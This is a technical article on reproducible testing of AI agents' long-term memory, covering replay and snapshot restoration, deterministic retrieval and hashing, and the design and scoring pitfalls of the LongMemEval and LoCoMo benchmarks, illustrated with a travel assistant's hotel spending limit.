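A second experiment on the same case had a clearer consequence. The agent had logged in 20 times. Every login produced the same token in the archived run and in the replay with resets, but the replay with the declared settings produced 20 different tokens. The agent's code printed only the first token, so the output check couldn't detect the difference. Liu and Lu added a short program that logged out with the latest token and then tried to create a playlist with the first one. When the 20 tokens were different, the first was still valid and the service created the playlist. When they were all the same, logging out had cancelled the token, so the service refused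 the request. When Liu and Lu forced both versions to use a single token, the service refused both requests. When they forced the tokens to be different, it accepted both, although they completed only one of the two comparisons planned for this condition.

AppWorld's agents in this archive had no memory across sessions, but the lesson also applies to the travel assistant. A restored copy may give the right answer about the hotel limit but hold a login that fails at the next step. How often this happens is unknown. The audit covers one old version of AppWorld and one historical collection of failed runs from a single agent program and model. Liu and Lu chose the token case because it was informative. They also replayed 12 cases from another benchmark, mostly involving file operations, and found no differences. Their paper is an unreviewed preprint.

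### Probing without writing back

A test can easily corrupt the restored July store. Suppose the tester asks the assistant, "What's my hotel limit?", and it finds the March note and answers £150. If the memory system treats this as an ordinary session, it may save a new note, with today's date, that the limit is £150. When the tester then asks for a room in Leeds, the store holds two notes with the old limit, and one of them is more recent than the June note with the correct one. If she had asked for the room first, the store would not have contained the new note. Her results would therefore depend on the order of her questions and on the assistant's earlier answers.

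Read-only probing, the method of Al-Tawaha and colleagues, prevents this by freezing the store. How to freeze it depends on the agent. If separate software writes the memory after a session ends, the tester can switch that software off, and the agent won't notice during the probe. An agent that edits its own memory files is harder to freeze, because blocking its writes causes errors that it may spend several steps trying to fix. For such an agent, it is probably better to allow the writes and restore the snapshot before the next probe. This takes longer, but it also removes other leftovers, such as a room the agent booked in a test system during the previous probe.

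Marking the result can also interfere with saving the agent's state. Liu and Lu found that when AppWorld's checker ran in the same process as the replay, it redirected some of the program's links from the agent's final database to the starting one. The agent's data was intact, but a later export could come from the wrong database. Exporting after the check would have reduced the number of reproduced cases from 68 to 58 with resets, and from 42 to 35 without. To continue a run after marking it, they ran the checker in a separate process. A tester who inspects an agent's memory between probes can take a similar precaution by inspecting a copy.

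### Restoring files alongside the run

The AgentRewind system of Zhuang and colleagues links the record of a run to the files as they were at each step. Each log entry covers one model call or tool call and names two git commits (saved versions of the agent's working folder), one from before the call and one from after. AgentRewind keeps these commits in a repository outside the folder, so they don't mix with any repository the agent is working on. To go back to a model call, it loads the messages recorded there and returns the files to the commit from before the call. It deletes files the agent has created since, reverses edits and restores deleted files.

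With a log like this, a developer could look up what MEMORY.md contained when the assistant made a particular decision, as long as the file was in the working folder. A rewind would not remove later notes from a memory database stored elsewhere. Even inside the folder, AgentRewind leaves files of secrets as they are and deletes caches, so an index in a cache folder would disappear and the agent would have to rebuild it.

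Restoring an agent's messages without its files can be worse than restoring nothing. On 82 engineering tasks with GPT-5.4, a system that restored both completed 87.8%. It completed 43.9% when it restored only the messages, compared with 62.2% for an agent that never returned to an earlier state. These results come from one team and measure task completion rather than how faithful a test is, but they suggest that it is risky to restore July's notes while leaving October's bookings in the database. Pakhomov and Nijkamp raise the same concern about experiments that repair an agent's history but not the damage to its environment, since the agent then faces a combination that would not normally occur.

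### What a restore can't undo

AgentRewind can't reverse network requests, calls to external services or changes in programs that run outside the working folder, so it can't undo a sent email or a card payment. If the assistant books the £140 room and the developer then restores the snapshot from before the booking, the hotel still has the reservation, the employee still has the confirmation email, and the firm has still paid. The restored assistant has no record of this and may book and pay again.

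*Planarian* (2026) describes a runtime that takes snapshots of local files and processes and records a compensating action for each change to a remote service. To roll back, it restores the local snapshot and carries out the compensating actions, such as cancelling a hotel booking, so the remote service doesn't need to support snapshots. This is only a partial solution, because a cancellation doesn't return the world to its earlier state. The hotel may keep a fee or somebody else may take the room. Similarly, no compensating action can undo the fact that an employee has read an email.

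Rhodes and Kang accept this limit in their own system. They claim only that a replay is consistent with the recorded context, not that outside services, tools or models are unchanged. For the July test, the developer can serve the hotel's recorded responses or connect the assistant to a simulated booking site whose database is part of the snapshot. With the simulated site, she can repeat the booking as often as she likes without charging the firm's card, but she can't use it to check whether the real site has since changed its prices or cancellation rules.

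## Making retrieval return the same context

When the developer forks the July session and lets the travel assistant search its memory live, she needs every search of the restored store to find the same notes. Retrieval is deterministic if the same memory store, query and settings always produce byte-identical context, meaning the same notes in the same order with the same text around them. Order matters because changing it changes the reader's prompt and therefore the prompt's hash.

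Many memory systems search by meaning. The software compares the query's vector (the list of numbers from the embedding model) with the stored vector of each note. A common measure is cosine similarity:

s(q, d) = Σ q(i)d(i) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the query's vector, d is the note's vector, and |q| and |d| are their lengths. The software sorts the notes by score and puts the top k into the reader's prompt. Some systems also search by keyword, or rescore the best candidates with a reranker, a second model that reads the query and a note together.

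### When two notes have nearly the same score

The assistant's March and June notes differ only in the amount and the date, so their vectors are very similar. Suppose the assistant retrieves only the top note, and the search for "hotel limit" gives these made-up scores:

| | £150 note (March) | £200 note (June) | Note retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.8123003 | 0.8123004 | £200 |
| After a tiny numerical change | 0.8123004 | 0.8123003 | £150 |
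| Original scores rounded to BF16 | 0.8125 | 0.8125 | Depends on the tie-break |

In the original run, the £200 note scores one ten-millionth higher than the £150 note. In the second row, each score has moved by that amount and the order is reversed, so the reader receives only the £150 note and the assistant books the room by the ring road.

Changes of this size do occur. In *Valori*, Gudur (2025) ran the same embedding model and code on a Windows PC and a MacBook, which have different types of processor. He compared the first five numbers of one vector, and all five differed by about 0.00000003 to 0.00000013. Such differences can change the seventh decimal place of a similarity score. But he didn't report a search whose results changed, and two real notes would rarely be as close as the ones in the table.

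Batching can make embeddings from a single machine vary, as it does with language models' output. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested this on 337 public documents about blood glucose meters. He embedded them in one run alone, then in two simultaneous runs, using a common serving program without protection against batch effects. The vectors differed between the solitary run and the simultaneous ones for at least 332 documents. The vectors were identical when he used a server that embedded one text at a time.

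*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) traces the effect to matrix multiplication. On every processor tested, NVIDIA's standard library gave a different result for one input at 11 of 12 batch sizes than when it processed that input alone. Short texts may be more affected. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), which tested language models rather than embedding models, batch size stopped affecting how prompts were processed once they were longer than about 4,000 tokens, and memory notes are usually much shorter than that.

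Wang and Tallent (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, ran three embedding models in eight configurations, five times each. Each configuration produced the same vectors in all five runs. This doesn't contradict Suzuki's finding, because they repeated the same job, whereas he changed what else the server was doing.

A tester who runs the embedding model can keep the same processor model and number format, and either fix the batch size or embed one text at a time. A tester who uses a hosted service can embed each probe's query once, save the vector and use it in every rerun.

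### Ties

The last row of the table shows a different problem, which is that rounding can make two notes with clearly different scores tie. BF16 is a 16-bit number format that many models use to save time and memory. Between 0.5 and 1, its values are 1/256 apart, so scores of 0.811 and 0.814 both round to 0.8125.

Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, measured how much such ties matter. They gave rerankers 717 queries with 100 candidate passages each and calculated the best and worst results that reordering the tied passages could produce. For one small Qwen reranker in BF16, these were 25.6 points apart on a 100-point measure of ranking quality. Converting the model's outputs to 32-bit numbers just before the final scoring step reduced the gap to 1.1 points. This added almost no overhead because the rest of the model still ran in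 BF16.

Some ties remain, and the software has to break them. Lucene, a widely used search library, orders tied documents by the internal numbers it assigns when indexing them. If it indexes documents in parallel threads, these numbers can differ between rebuilds. Lin and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Score Ties on Repeatability in Document Ranking*, built five indexes of each of seven collections and found that search quality usually changed only in the fourth decimal place. The largest differences were in collections of tweets, which tie more often because many have the same length. Short memory notes may tie often for the same reason.

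They solve this by breaking ties with an identifier that stays the same in every rebuild, which made simple queries 18% to 26% slower. For tweets, they put the most recent first. That rule would also suit the travel assistant, because it would rank the £200 note above the £150 one.

A fixed tie-break can still distort a test score. In Yang and colleagues' data, the relevant passages tended to come early in the files. Keeping tied passages in file order gave the Qwen reranker 75.0 points, compared with an average of 68.4 over all possible orders. The higher score is repeatable, but it partly reflects the arrangement of the files.

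### How the index was built

Exact search compares the query with every vector in the store. For large collections this is slow, so many systems use approximate nearest-neighbour search instead. The most common method is HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), which links each vector to some of its neighbours in a graph. A search starts at an entry point and moves along the links towards vectors closer to the query, keeping a list of the best candidates it has met. It can miss the closest note if no good path leads there. Recall measures how often this happens:

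recall = |A ∩ E| / |E|

E is the set of notes that exact search returns, and A is the set that approximate search returns.

The graph depends on how the software built it. Suzuki built indexes from the same 4,977 passages and ran 33 queries. In hnswlib, a standard HNSW program, with the default candidate list of 10, rebuilt indexes gave the same results only if a single thread added the passages in a fixed order. In Elasticsearch, a popular search engine, an identical rebuild of a default vector index changed the results of 3 of the 33 queries. Wang and Tallent fixed the random seeds and the number of threads, and got identical rankings over five rebuilds from every index type in FAISS, another search library. These results suggest that approximate search can be repeatable if the tester controls how the index is built.

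The order in which vectors enter the index also affects what the search finds. In *The Impacts of Data, Ordering, and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Recall* (2024), Elliott and Clark, who both worked at a company that sells vector search, sorted vectors by a geometric property before adding them, and recall fell by as much as 12.8 percentage points. When they added real product images category by category, the order of the categories changed recall by up to 8 points. The effect can be much smaller. In *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026), shuffling the vectors improved accuracy by an average of 1.98 points on one dataset and 0.12 on another.

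HNSW's performance guarantees assume that vectors arrive in random order. An agent's notes arrive in the order of its conversations, so a dozen notes about one trip may arrive close together. If a developer rebuilds the index from an alphabetical export, searches over the same notes may return different results.

Deleting a note may not undo the effect of adding it. Elasticsearch's keyword search scores a document partly by how common its words are across the whole index, and deleted documents stay in the index for a while. When Suzuki added a document and then deleted it, the ranking changed, and the original scores came back only after he forced the engine to purge deleted documents. The same could happen to a tester who lets a probe write a note and then deletes it, so restoring the snapshot is safer.

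Exact search is one remedy for all of this. A single user's memory may hold only a few thousand notes, so comparing a query with every note is fast. Another remedy is a longer candidate list. With 100 or more candidates, all of Suzuki's hnswlib indexes returned the same results as exact search.

But if the deployed assistant uses approximate search with short lists, either change makes retrieval more accurate for the tester than it is for the employee. Elliott and Clark ranked 16 embedding models using exact search and again using approximate search, and some moved by up to three places. To test the assistant as deployed, the developer should copy its index and keep the same search settings.

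### Changes in the query, the embedding model and the date

Some agents use a language model to write search queries. For the July request, the model might write "hotel limit" in one run and "Leeds accommodation budget" in the next, and the second query could easily bring up different notes. Even a deterministic search can't prevent this, because its input has changed.

Suzuki's tests of hosted models give some idea of how often the wording of a query might vary. He sent each of 70 requests five times a day, on two days, to seven models through two services each. All 14 combinations of model and service sometimes returned different outputs for the same request. At temperature zero, Claude Haiku 4.5's output varied on 31 of the 70 requests in one day through Anthropic's own service, but on only 2 through Amazon's. The outputs were assessments with reasons and quotations, so a query of a few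 words would probably vary less often. A tester who is testing only memory search can save the query from the original run and reuse it every time. If she is testing the whole agent, she should let the query vary and record each one, because writing queries is part of the agent's behaviour.

Changing the embedding model has a much larger effect than rounding. Wang and Tallent compared three well-known models on the same 5,000 documents, using exact search. For the same query, any two models shared on average 43% to 54% of their top 50 results. A provider that replaces its embedding model could therefore change much of what an agent retrieves, even if nobody has edited a note. If the tester has to move to a new version, she should treat the results as coming from a different agent.

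Changing the hardware falls between the two. When Suzuki moved his whole system to a different model of graphics processor, with the same software and settings, the retrieved passages changed for 126 of 776 questions. Part of the change came from the program that reads scanned pages, which produced slightly different text on the new processor.

The date matters if the search favours recent notes. Suppose a system adds a bonus of 0.2 × 2^(−age/30) to each similarity score, where age is in days. On 15 July, a note from 15 June gets a bonus of 0.100 and one from 15 March gets 0.012. If the March note's similarity score is 0.02 higher, the June note still ranks higher overall. If the developer runs the same test on 15 December using the real date, the bonuses are about 0.003 and 0.0003, and the March note ranks higher. Filters such as "the last 90 days" and prompts that describe a note as "four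 weeks old" also change with the date, so the search and the prompt must use the restored clock too.

### Hashing each stage

Suzuki also built a system to be deterministic from start to finish. It uses exact search, embeds one text at a time, fixes the software and processor, and saves a hash of the output at every stage. He ran it on 776 questions, then repeated the process from empty databases with the documents in other orders, with different numbers of simultaneous jobs, after deliberate interruptions, and on another machine with the same processor model. The retrieved passages matched for all 776 questions every time. He works for the company that sells the system, and nobody outside it has repeated the test. The test also used a fixed collection of documents rather than a memory that grows with each conversation.

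Hashing the output of every stage helps because the first hash that differs between runs shows where the difference began. If the query's hash matches but the vector's doesn't, the embedding step changed. If the ranked list matches but the final context doesn't, the difference comes from the code that puts the notes into the prompt. The last hash should cover the exact text the reader receives, including dates and headings.

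Gudur's Valori makes the store itself deterministic by converting each vector to fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an implied decimal point. Adding integers gives the same answer in any order on any processor. When Gudur copied a store of 10,000 vectors from one type of processor to the other, its hash and the order of its search results stayed the same. Valori's top-ten results overlapped by 99.8% with those of an ordinary index. Valori doesn't remove differences that arise before storage, such as when the embedding model gives different vectors on different machines.

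### The Archivist retrieval chain

Chanhnourack (2026), in *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, describes a memory system in which everything before the reader is deterministic. The system is the search component of Archivist, a product of the company he works for. He tested it on LongMemEval-S, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories. The histories contain the answers to 470 of them, and for the other 30 the system should decline to answer. Each history has roughly 40 to 60 sessions. The chain has four stages before the reader:

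1. Three searches nominate sessions. One compares embeddings, one matches keywords, and the third uses embeddings to add sessions that the other two missed.
2. A reranker scores every nominated session against the question. It uses a fixed batch size and 16-bit numbers, and it breaks ties by the session's earlier rank.
3. A compiler builds a packet of at most 16 sessions and about 40,000 tokens. The top ten from the embedding search always come first, and the reranker's order fills the remaining places.
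4. For 240 of the 470 answerable questions, a program adds an index of the evidence, such as a timeline or a list of things that might need counting.

The reader then receives the packet, any index and the question. Chanhnourack checked that compiling the packets twice gave identical bytes. He also shuffled the benchmark's correct answers and renamed its questions to check that neither change affected the packets. The packets contained every session marked as evidence for 462 of the 470 answerable questions.

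He traces one question through the whole chain: "How many different doctors did I visit?" The history has 45 sessions and about 78,000 words, and the evidence is in three sessions from the same week. The embedding and keyword searches missed all three sessions, but the third search found them. A simpler version of the system, which read just the ten sessions from the embedding search, answered that there was no record of any doctor's visit.

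In the full version, the three sessions were 13th, 15th and 16th in the packet. The index listed nine phrases as possible doctor's visits, including a passport renewal. The reader, a Claude Opus model, listed a family doctor, an ear, nose and throat specialist and a dermatologist. It counted two mentions of Dr Patel as one person, left out a colonoscopy that the user was only considering, and correctly answered three.

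One of the three sessions was in the last available place, so a small change in a reranking score could have pushed it out. Chanhnourack calls the example unusual because only ten evidence sessions across all the packets depended on the third search alone, and three of them belong to this question.

Because the packets are fixed, Chanhnourack could give the same ones to different readers. The scores ran from 93 correct answers out of 500, for a small Nemotron model, to 479, for Claude Opus. Four other models scored between 455 and 476, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 436. Retrieval can't explain this spread, but factors other than the models may explain part of it. Most of the readers ran inside command-line agents with tools available. Each call to Claude Opus also included about 60,000 characters of Chanhnourack's own instructions and notes, and he couldn't tell whether the Nemotron score was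 due to the model or to the way it was served. The same reader's score also varied by a few questions between passes.

The report is unreviewed, and its only author works for the company behind the product. Anyone can try another reader on the public packets, but the code for the four stages is private, so nobody else can check that they are deterministic or build packets for new questions. The author also used all 500 questions while developing the system, so the figure of 462 doesn't show how often it would find all the evidence in an unfamiliar history.

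### Repeatable retrieval can still be wrong

Chanhnourack's simpler ten-session packets are as repeatable as the full ones because they are the first part of the same files. However, for 34 of the 500 questions, they lacked at least one session of evidence. A GPT-6.1 reader answered 11 of those 34 questions correctly with the short packets, and 29 with the full packets and the extra indexes and instructions.

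Failures to find stored evidence seem to be common. *EvalMem* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to diagnose why a memory system gave a wrong answer, and applies it to seven systems on LoCoMo, another benchmark of long conversations. Retrieval problems contributed to wrong answers on 22.1% of the questions, compared with 7.7% for problems in writing the memory and 6.5% for problems in using the evidence. A missing fact counted as a retrieval problem only if the tool could find it in the store. These figures come from one team and depend on the language models' diagnoses.

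Deterministic retrieval would not have corrected those answers. If the assistant's search always ranks the March note first, every rerun of the July session will retrieve £150 and the hashes will match, so the developer also has to check whether the context contains the £200.

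## What LongMemEval and LoCoMo measure

LongMemEval and LoCoMo are two widely used benchmarks for testing whether a memory system finds the right notes. Each supplies a long history of dated conversations, questions about it and the correct answers. The system receives the history and then answers the questions. The benchmarks differ in who is talking, how long the history is and which mistakes lower the score.

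### LongMemEval

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) built *LongMemEval* from a list of 164 user attributes, such as belongings and life events. A language model wrote background paragraphs about imaginary users and proposed questions, which human experts filtered and rewrote to produce the final 500. The experts then broke each answer into separate facts. For each fact, a model played both sides of a new conversation between a user and an assistant, with instructions to reveal the fact indirectly. For example, a user who has just bought a car might ask for help with insurance. People then checked and edited these conversations.

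The last step was to hide the evidence among unrelated sessions, some generated and some from public collections of chatbot conversations. Each test case is a tuple (S, q, t_q, a), where S is the list of dated sessions, q is the question, t_q is the date of the question, and a is the answer. The system receives the sessions one at a time, in order, and gets the question only after the last one.

One of the questions is "How many sessions of the bereavement support group did I attend?" Vectorize, which makes a memory system called Hindsight, has published Hindsight's answer and the memories it used. The user mentions three sessions in a conversation from May 2023 and five sessions in a later conversation from October. The question comes in November, so the correct answer is five. A system that finds only the older conversation will answer three, which is the same problem as with the travel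 assistant's hotel limit.

The benchmark covers five abilities. The examples in this table show what each would mean for the travel assistant.

| Ability | What the system has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information extraction | Recall a detail that the user or the assistant mentioned | Which hotel did you suggest in March? |
| Multi-session reasoning | Combine facts from several sessions | How many nights have I spent in Leeds this year? |
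| Knowledge updates | Use the latest version of a fact that changed | What's my hotel limit? |
| Temporal reasoning | Work with dates | How long after my March trip did my limit change? |
| Abstention | Notice that the history doesn't contain the answer | What's my limit for flights? (She never mentioned one.) |

Wu and colleagues made LongMemEval's 30 abstention questions by rewriting ordinary ones to contain a false premise. These are only 6% of the questions, so a system that never says it doesn't know could still score 94%.

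The 500 questions come with three sets of histories. In LongMemEval-S, each history has about 40 sessions and 115,000 tokens. In LongMemEval-M, each has about 500 sessions and 1.5 million tokens. The third set, called "oracle", contains only the sessions needed for the answer. A tester can use it to separate the reader model's mistakes from those of the memory system. If the reader model gets a question wrong when given only the evidence, better retrieval probably won't help.

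Wu and colleagues released a cleaned version of LongMemEval in September 2025. According to a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, the cleaning removed "noisy history sessions" that interfered with the correctness of answers. Scores from before and after that date may therefore come from different histories. Hugging Face's *Cleaned Version of LongMemEval* is an unrelated dataset that omits ambiguous questions and repairs the evidence-only histories. A test report should name the exact file, because "cleaned LongMemEval" could mean either.

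A judge model, originally a 2024 version of GPT-4o, marks each answer right or wrong, with different instructions for different types of question. Wu and colleagues found that it agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time. However, judges and answer keys both make mistakes, which affects how reproducible scores are. People labelled where the evidence is, so a tester can also score retrieval separately. Recall@k is the share of the labelled evidence that appears in the top k results. The official script leaves the 30 abstention questions out of this measure because they have no evidence to find.

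### Indexing, retrieval and reading

Wu and colleagues also used the benchmark to compare ways of building a memory system. They divide the work into indexing (turning each session into stored items), retrieval (finding items for a question) and reading (producing an answer from them). Across these stages, the designer chooses what text to store, what text to search on, how to turn the question into a search, and how to present the retrieved items for reading.

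Storing extracted facts in place of the conversations lowered accuracy on LongMemEval-M because the extraction lost details, although the facts helped on questions that combine several sessions. Keeping the conversations and adding the extracted facts to the searched text worked better, raising recall by an average of 9.4% and accuracy by 5.4%. For questions about time, a model first worked out which dates the question referred to, and the system searched only that period. This raised recall by an average of 11.3% when the stored items were single exchanges and 6.8% when they were whole sessions. The gain depended on a strong model, since a small Llama model often got the dates wrong.

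Even with only the evidence sessions in the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy varied by up to 10 points depending on how the sessions were formatted and whether it took notes before answering.

The original scores are now mainly of historical interest. In August 2024, annotators typed short histories of three to six sessions into ChatGPT and its rival Coze, then asked 97 of the questions in new sessions. ChatGPT answered 58% correctly with GPT-4o and 71% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, whereas GPT-4o with the whole history in its prompt answered 92%. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important facts as the conversations went on, and Coze often failed to save facts that the user mentioned indirectly. On the much longer histories of LongMemEval-S, GPT-4o answered 87.0% correctly when its prompt contained only the evidence, but 60.6% when it contained the whole history.

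### LoCoMo

LoCoMo's conversations are between two simulated friends, and neither plays an AI assistant. *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) generated them by giving each of two language-model agents a persona and a timeline of causally linked life events. The agents chatted over many sessions and could share images. Human annotators then edited the conversations to make them consistent and match the timelines.

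A memory system tested on LoCoMo therefore stores and searches a conversation it had no part in. Wu and colleagues criticise LoCoMo for this and for not testing whether a system remembers what an assistant said or copes with facts that change. A system could do well on LoCoMo and still give the employee her March limit.

The LoCoMo paper describes 50 conversations, but the public file has 10. In a GitHub post for the project, adymaharana explained that the file keeps the longest ones. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) gives averages of about 19 sessions and 9,200 tokens for the 50, while *AMA* (2026) gives about 27 sessions and 16,600 tokens for the 10. Several later papers, including *Hindsight is 20/20*, still describe the larger set, so the number of conversations a paper reports may not match the data behind its scores.

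The 10 conversations come with 1,986 questions in five categories. Single-hop questions need one fact, multi-hop questions combine several, temporal questions concern dates, and open-domain questions also need general knowledge. Adversarial questions have no answer in the conversation. In one conversation, Melanie tells her friend Caroline about running a charity race. One single-hop question is "What did Melanie realize after the charity race?", and the answer is "self-care is important". An adversarial question asks what *Caroline* realised after her charity race, although Caroline didn't run one.

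The original scoring method counts words that the system's answer shares with the official one:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the system's words that appear in the official answer, and R is the share of the official answer's words that appear in the system's. If the official answer is "self-care is important" and a system answers "Melanie realised that self-care is important", P is 3/6 and R is 3/3, so F1 is 0.67. The wrong answer "self-care is unimportant" also gets an F1 of 0.67, because P and R are both 2/3. Many later papers also use a judge. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025), for example, reports F1 and the average of three passes by a GPT-4o-mini judge.

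### What is lost without the adversarial questions

Most papers leave out LoCoMo's 446 adversarial questions and use the other 1,540. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) explains that most of the systems it compares do not support adversarial questions. *SAGE* (2026) says these questions have no official answers and test abstention, not the quality of what a system writes to memory. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) says they fall outside the standard question-answering comparison. Some papers leave them out by convention, and *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) cites only "prior work" for doing so.

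These are reasonable grounds if the aim is to compare how systems store facts. But without these questions, LoCoMo doesn't penalise a system for answering when it should say that it doesn't know, or directly test whether it attributes one person's facts to another. If the travel assistant had no hotel limit for a new employee and used her manager's, the remaining questions would not expose the error.

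Leaving out the adversarial questions can also change which system scores higher. *Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on all five categories. Some models received the whole conversation in the prompt, while the memory systems Mem0 and A-Mem used GPT-4o as their reader. The last column below excludes the adversarial questions and is calculated from the published category scores and the number of questions in each category (841 single-hop, 282 multi-hop, 321 temporal and 96 open-domain).

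| | Adversarial only | All five categories | Without adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole conversation | 73.0 | 71.8 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4.1, whole conversation | 37.3 | 62.2 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o, whole conversation | 49.0 | 63.0 | 66.1 |
| A-Mem with GPT-4o | 35.2 | 59.6 | 66.7 |
| Mem0 with GPT-4o | 30.5 | 57.2 | 64.9 |

On all five categories, GPT-4o scores about 3 points higher when it reads the whole conversation than when it uses A-Mem. Without the adversarial questions, A-Mem is 0.6 points ahead, which is too small a difference to rank them. Removing those questions also moves GPT-4.1 from roughly level with GPT-4o to more than 4 points ahead. (The published averages put GPT-4o 0.8 points ahead on all five categories, but weighting the category scores by the number of questions in each puts GPT-4.1 ahead by the same amount.) Both memory systems were much worse than GPT-4o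 alone at recognising questions with no answer, perhaps because a search always returns something.

### Scores in 2026

Scores on both benchmarks are now high. Chanhnourack's best result on LongMemEval-S, with Claude Opus as the reader, works out to 95.8%, though on questions he had used during development. On LoCoMo, *Beyond Recall* (2026) lists Mem0's self-reported score of 91.6 for its production system. It also lists the results from the original LoCoMo paper, where GPT-4-turbo scored 32.1 and people scored 87.9. Those original scores were measured on the 50 conversations by counting shared words, so Mem0's higher score doesn't necessarily mean it has overtaken people.

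Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even when the papers use the same benchmark. *T-Mem* (2026) reports LoCoMo scores with GPT-4o-mini as both reader and judge, averaged over three runs. *ContextFact* (2026) uses GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.5-27B as readers, and *MemFit* (2026) reports word overlap on four categories. Changing only the reader can change a score, as it did in Chanhnourack's tests. Mem0 scored 57.2 in Li and colleagues' test and 91.6 in its maker's, though the two tests probably also used different versions of the software.

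### Can a model pass without a memory system?

LoCoMo's conversations are short by current standards, and a LongMemEval-S history fits in a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of 128,000 tokens. A tester can therefore leave out the memory system and put the whole history in the prompt with the question. EvalScope, a benchmarking toolkit, does this by default with LongMemEval-S. *Memanto* (2026) cites recent analyses that suggest that as context windows grow, scores increasingly reflect the language model's reasoning rather than the quality of the memory system.

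LoCoMo is open to this objection. In Li and colleagues' full test, GPT-4o scored higher with the whole conversation than with any of the three memory systems they tried. *Latent Personal Memory* (2026) describes a method that compresses a user's history into a small set of numbers, which the model reads in place of the text. Qwen3-8B scored 33% on LoCoMo with this method and 71% when it read the whole conversation.

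*MemMachine* (2026), which describes another memory system, takes the opposite view, that memory systems beat full-context reading on LoCoMo even though the conversations fit in the context window, because models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long prompt. The near tie between A-Mem and GPT-4o on the four usual categories suggests that which approach scores higher depends on the reader model and the choice of questions. Either way, a memory system's LoCoMo score means little without the same reader's score on the whole conversation. *ContextFact* runs this comparison but excludes it from its ranking.

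The case for memory systems is stronger on efficiency. In the *Latent Personal Memory* tests, reading the whole LoCoMo conversation took 2.9 gigabytes of the model's working memory, compared with 15.3 megabytes for the compressed version, which was also about three times as efficient to run. These savings do little to make up for the many more answers the compressed version gets wrong, but the balance changes as histories grow. On another benchmark, PersonaMem, accuracy with the full text fell 14.5% below that of the compressed version once histories reached 128,000 tokens.

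Real histories soon get that long. An assistant with five sessions per working day, each as long as a LongMemEval-S session, would accumulate 115,000 tokens in eight working days and about 3.6 million in a year. LongMemEval-M is already too long for most models to read whole, though fewer papers use it. A test that gives the model the full history also skips the write and retrieval steps, where the travel assistant may have lost the £200. It measures what the reader can do with the whole history, but a deployed assistant has only what its memory system stored and retrieved.

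The histories in *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) are much longer, at 25 million or 115 million tokens. They record agents using websites, such as an online shop and an office help desk. The 451 questions cover what an experienced colleague would know, including how pages change, how to complete common tasks and which faults keep recurring. A memory system reads the records one by one and then, for each question, returns at most 200,000 tokens of context to a fixed reader. Because every system uses the same reader, differences in accuracy come from the memory.

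The benchmark also reports how long each query takes. Codex, an ordinary coding agent, searched the records as files and reached 69.3% accuracy, but took about three minutes per question. A version with added instructions and search scripts reached 72.5% and was 32% faster. A system based on conventional search was almost seven times as fast as Codex but reached only 57.8%. A traveller waiting for a booking might prefer the faster system, so accuracy alone is not enough to choose between them. The team tested its own systems and reported the results in a preprint.

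### Remembering and acting

Both benchmarks test whether a system can answer a question about the past. In July, the travel assistant had to realise without being asked that the hotel limit mattered, find it, and book accordingly. It might answer "£200" when asked directly and still book the £140 room. LongMemEval's preference questions come closest to testing this. The judge checks the system's suggestion against a description of what would suit the user, but the system still only has to write a good reply.

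Li and colleagues designed LoCoMo-Plus to test whether an agent uses relevant memories that don't resemble the later request. In their example, a user says she is preparing for an important exam and wants to avoid distractions. Much later, she asks whether to start watching a new television series. A good reply takes the exam into account, but the question shares no words with the earlier remark, so a search for similar text may well miss it.

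To make such cases, a language model wrote short dialogues that imply something lasting about a person, such as a goal, a value or a state of mind. People kept the ones worth remembering, and the model wrote a later question for each. The team discarded pairs that were too similar in wording or meaning, checked the rest by hand and inserted them into LoCoMo conversations. No single answer is correct. If c is the constraint that follows from the earlier remark, the set of acceptable answers is

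A(c) = {a : a is consistent with c}

and a judge decides whether the reply belongs to it. The usual set-up, according to *T-Mem*, has GPT-4o as the reader and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

The best score in Li and colleagues' tests was 26.1%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had scored 71.8% on the ordinary questions. GPT-4o scored 21.1% when given the whole conversation and between 14.9% and 17.2% with the three memory systems. Gemini had the earlier remark in its prompt every time, so it failed because it didn't apply the remark, not because of storage or search. The test comes from one team, and the scores depend on how strictly the judge interprets the constraint. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

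LoCoMo-Plus still marks a written reply. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) presents MERIT, a benchmark that marks what the agent has done. MERIT gives the agent tools that change a simulated world, then checks the final state of that world. Its harder tasks include facts that have changed, and the agent passes only if it acts on the latest value. For the travel assistant, the equivalent check would be whether the booking database contains a reservation at the £185 hotel.

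Acting on a memory also raises questions that don't come up when a system only has to recall it. Ding and colleagues treat memory question answering as one family of benchmarks among several. Others test actions guided by memory, changes in stored state or beliefs, and personalised or unprompted behaviour. They also describe six properties of anything an agent stores, and most of them matter to the £200 note:

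- Authority is what permits the note to influence a booking. The employee may not be entitled to raise her own limit.
- Scope is where it applies. The limit may be hers alone or cover the whole team.
- Mutability is whether the agent can revise or replace it.
- Provenance is where it came from and when.
- Recoverability is whether someone can reverse the note and the decisions based on it.
- Actionability is whether the agent should treat it as evidence, a preference or a binding rule.

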